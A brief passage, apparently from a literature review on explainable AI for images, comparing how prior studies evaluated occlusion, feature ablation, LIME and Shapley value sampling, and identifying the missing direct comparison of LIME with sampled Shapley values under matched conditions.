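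Pihlgren and Främling come closest. Apart from the soft edges, their grid results cover both feature ablation and occlusion with non-overlapping patches. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* also seems to use non-overlapping patches, since it counts one model call per grid square.

Only Blücher and colleagues compare sampled Shapley values with single removal, and they leave out LIME. The three studies that include LIME either estimate Shapley values by regression or omit them. A direct comparison of LIME with Shapley value sampling would need the same segments, baseline and number of calls for both, and it should include tests with a few hundred calls, where sampling error is still large.
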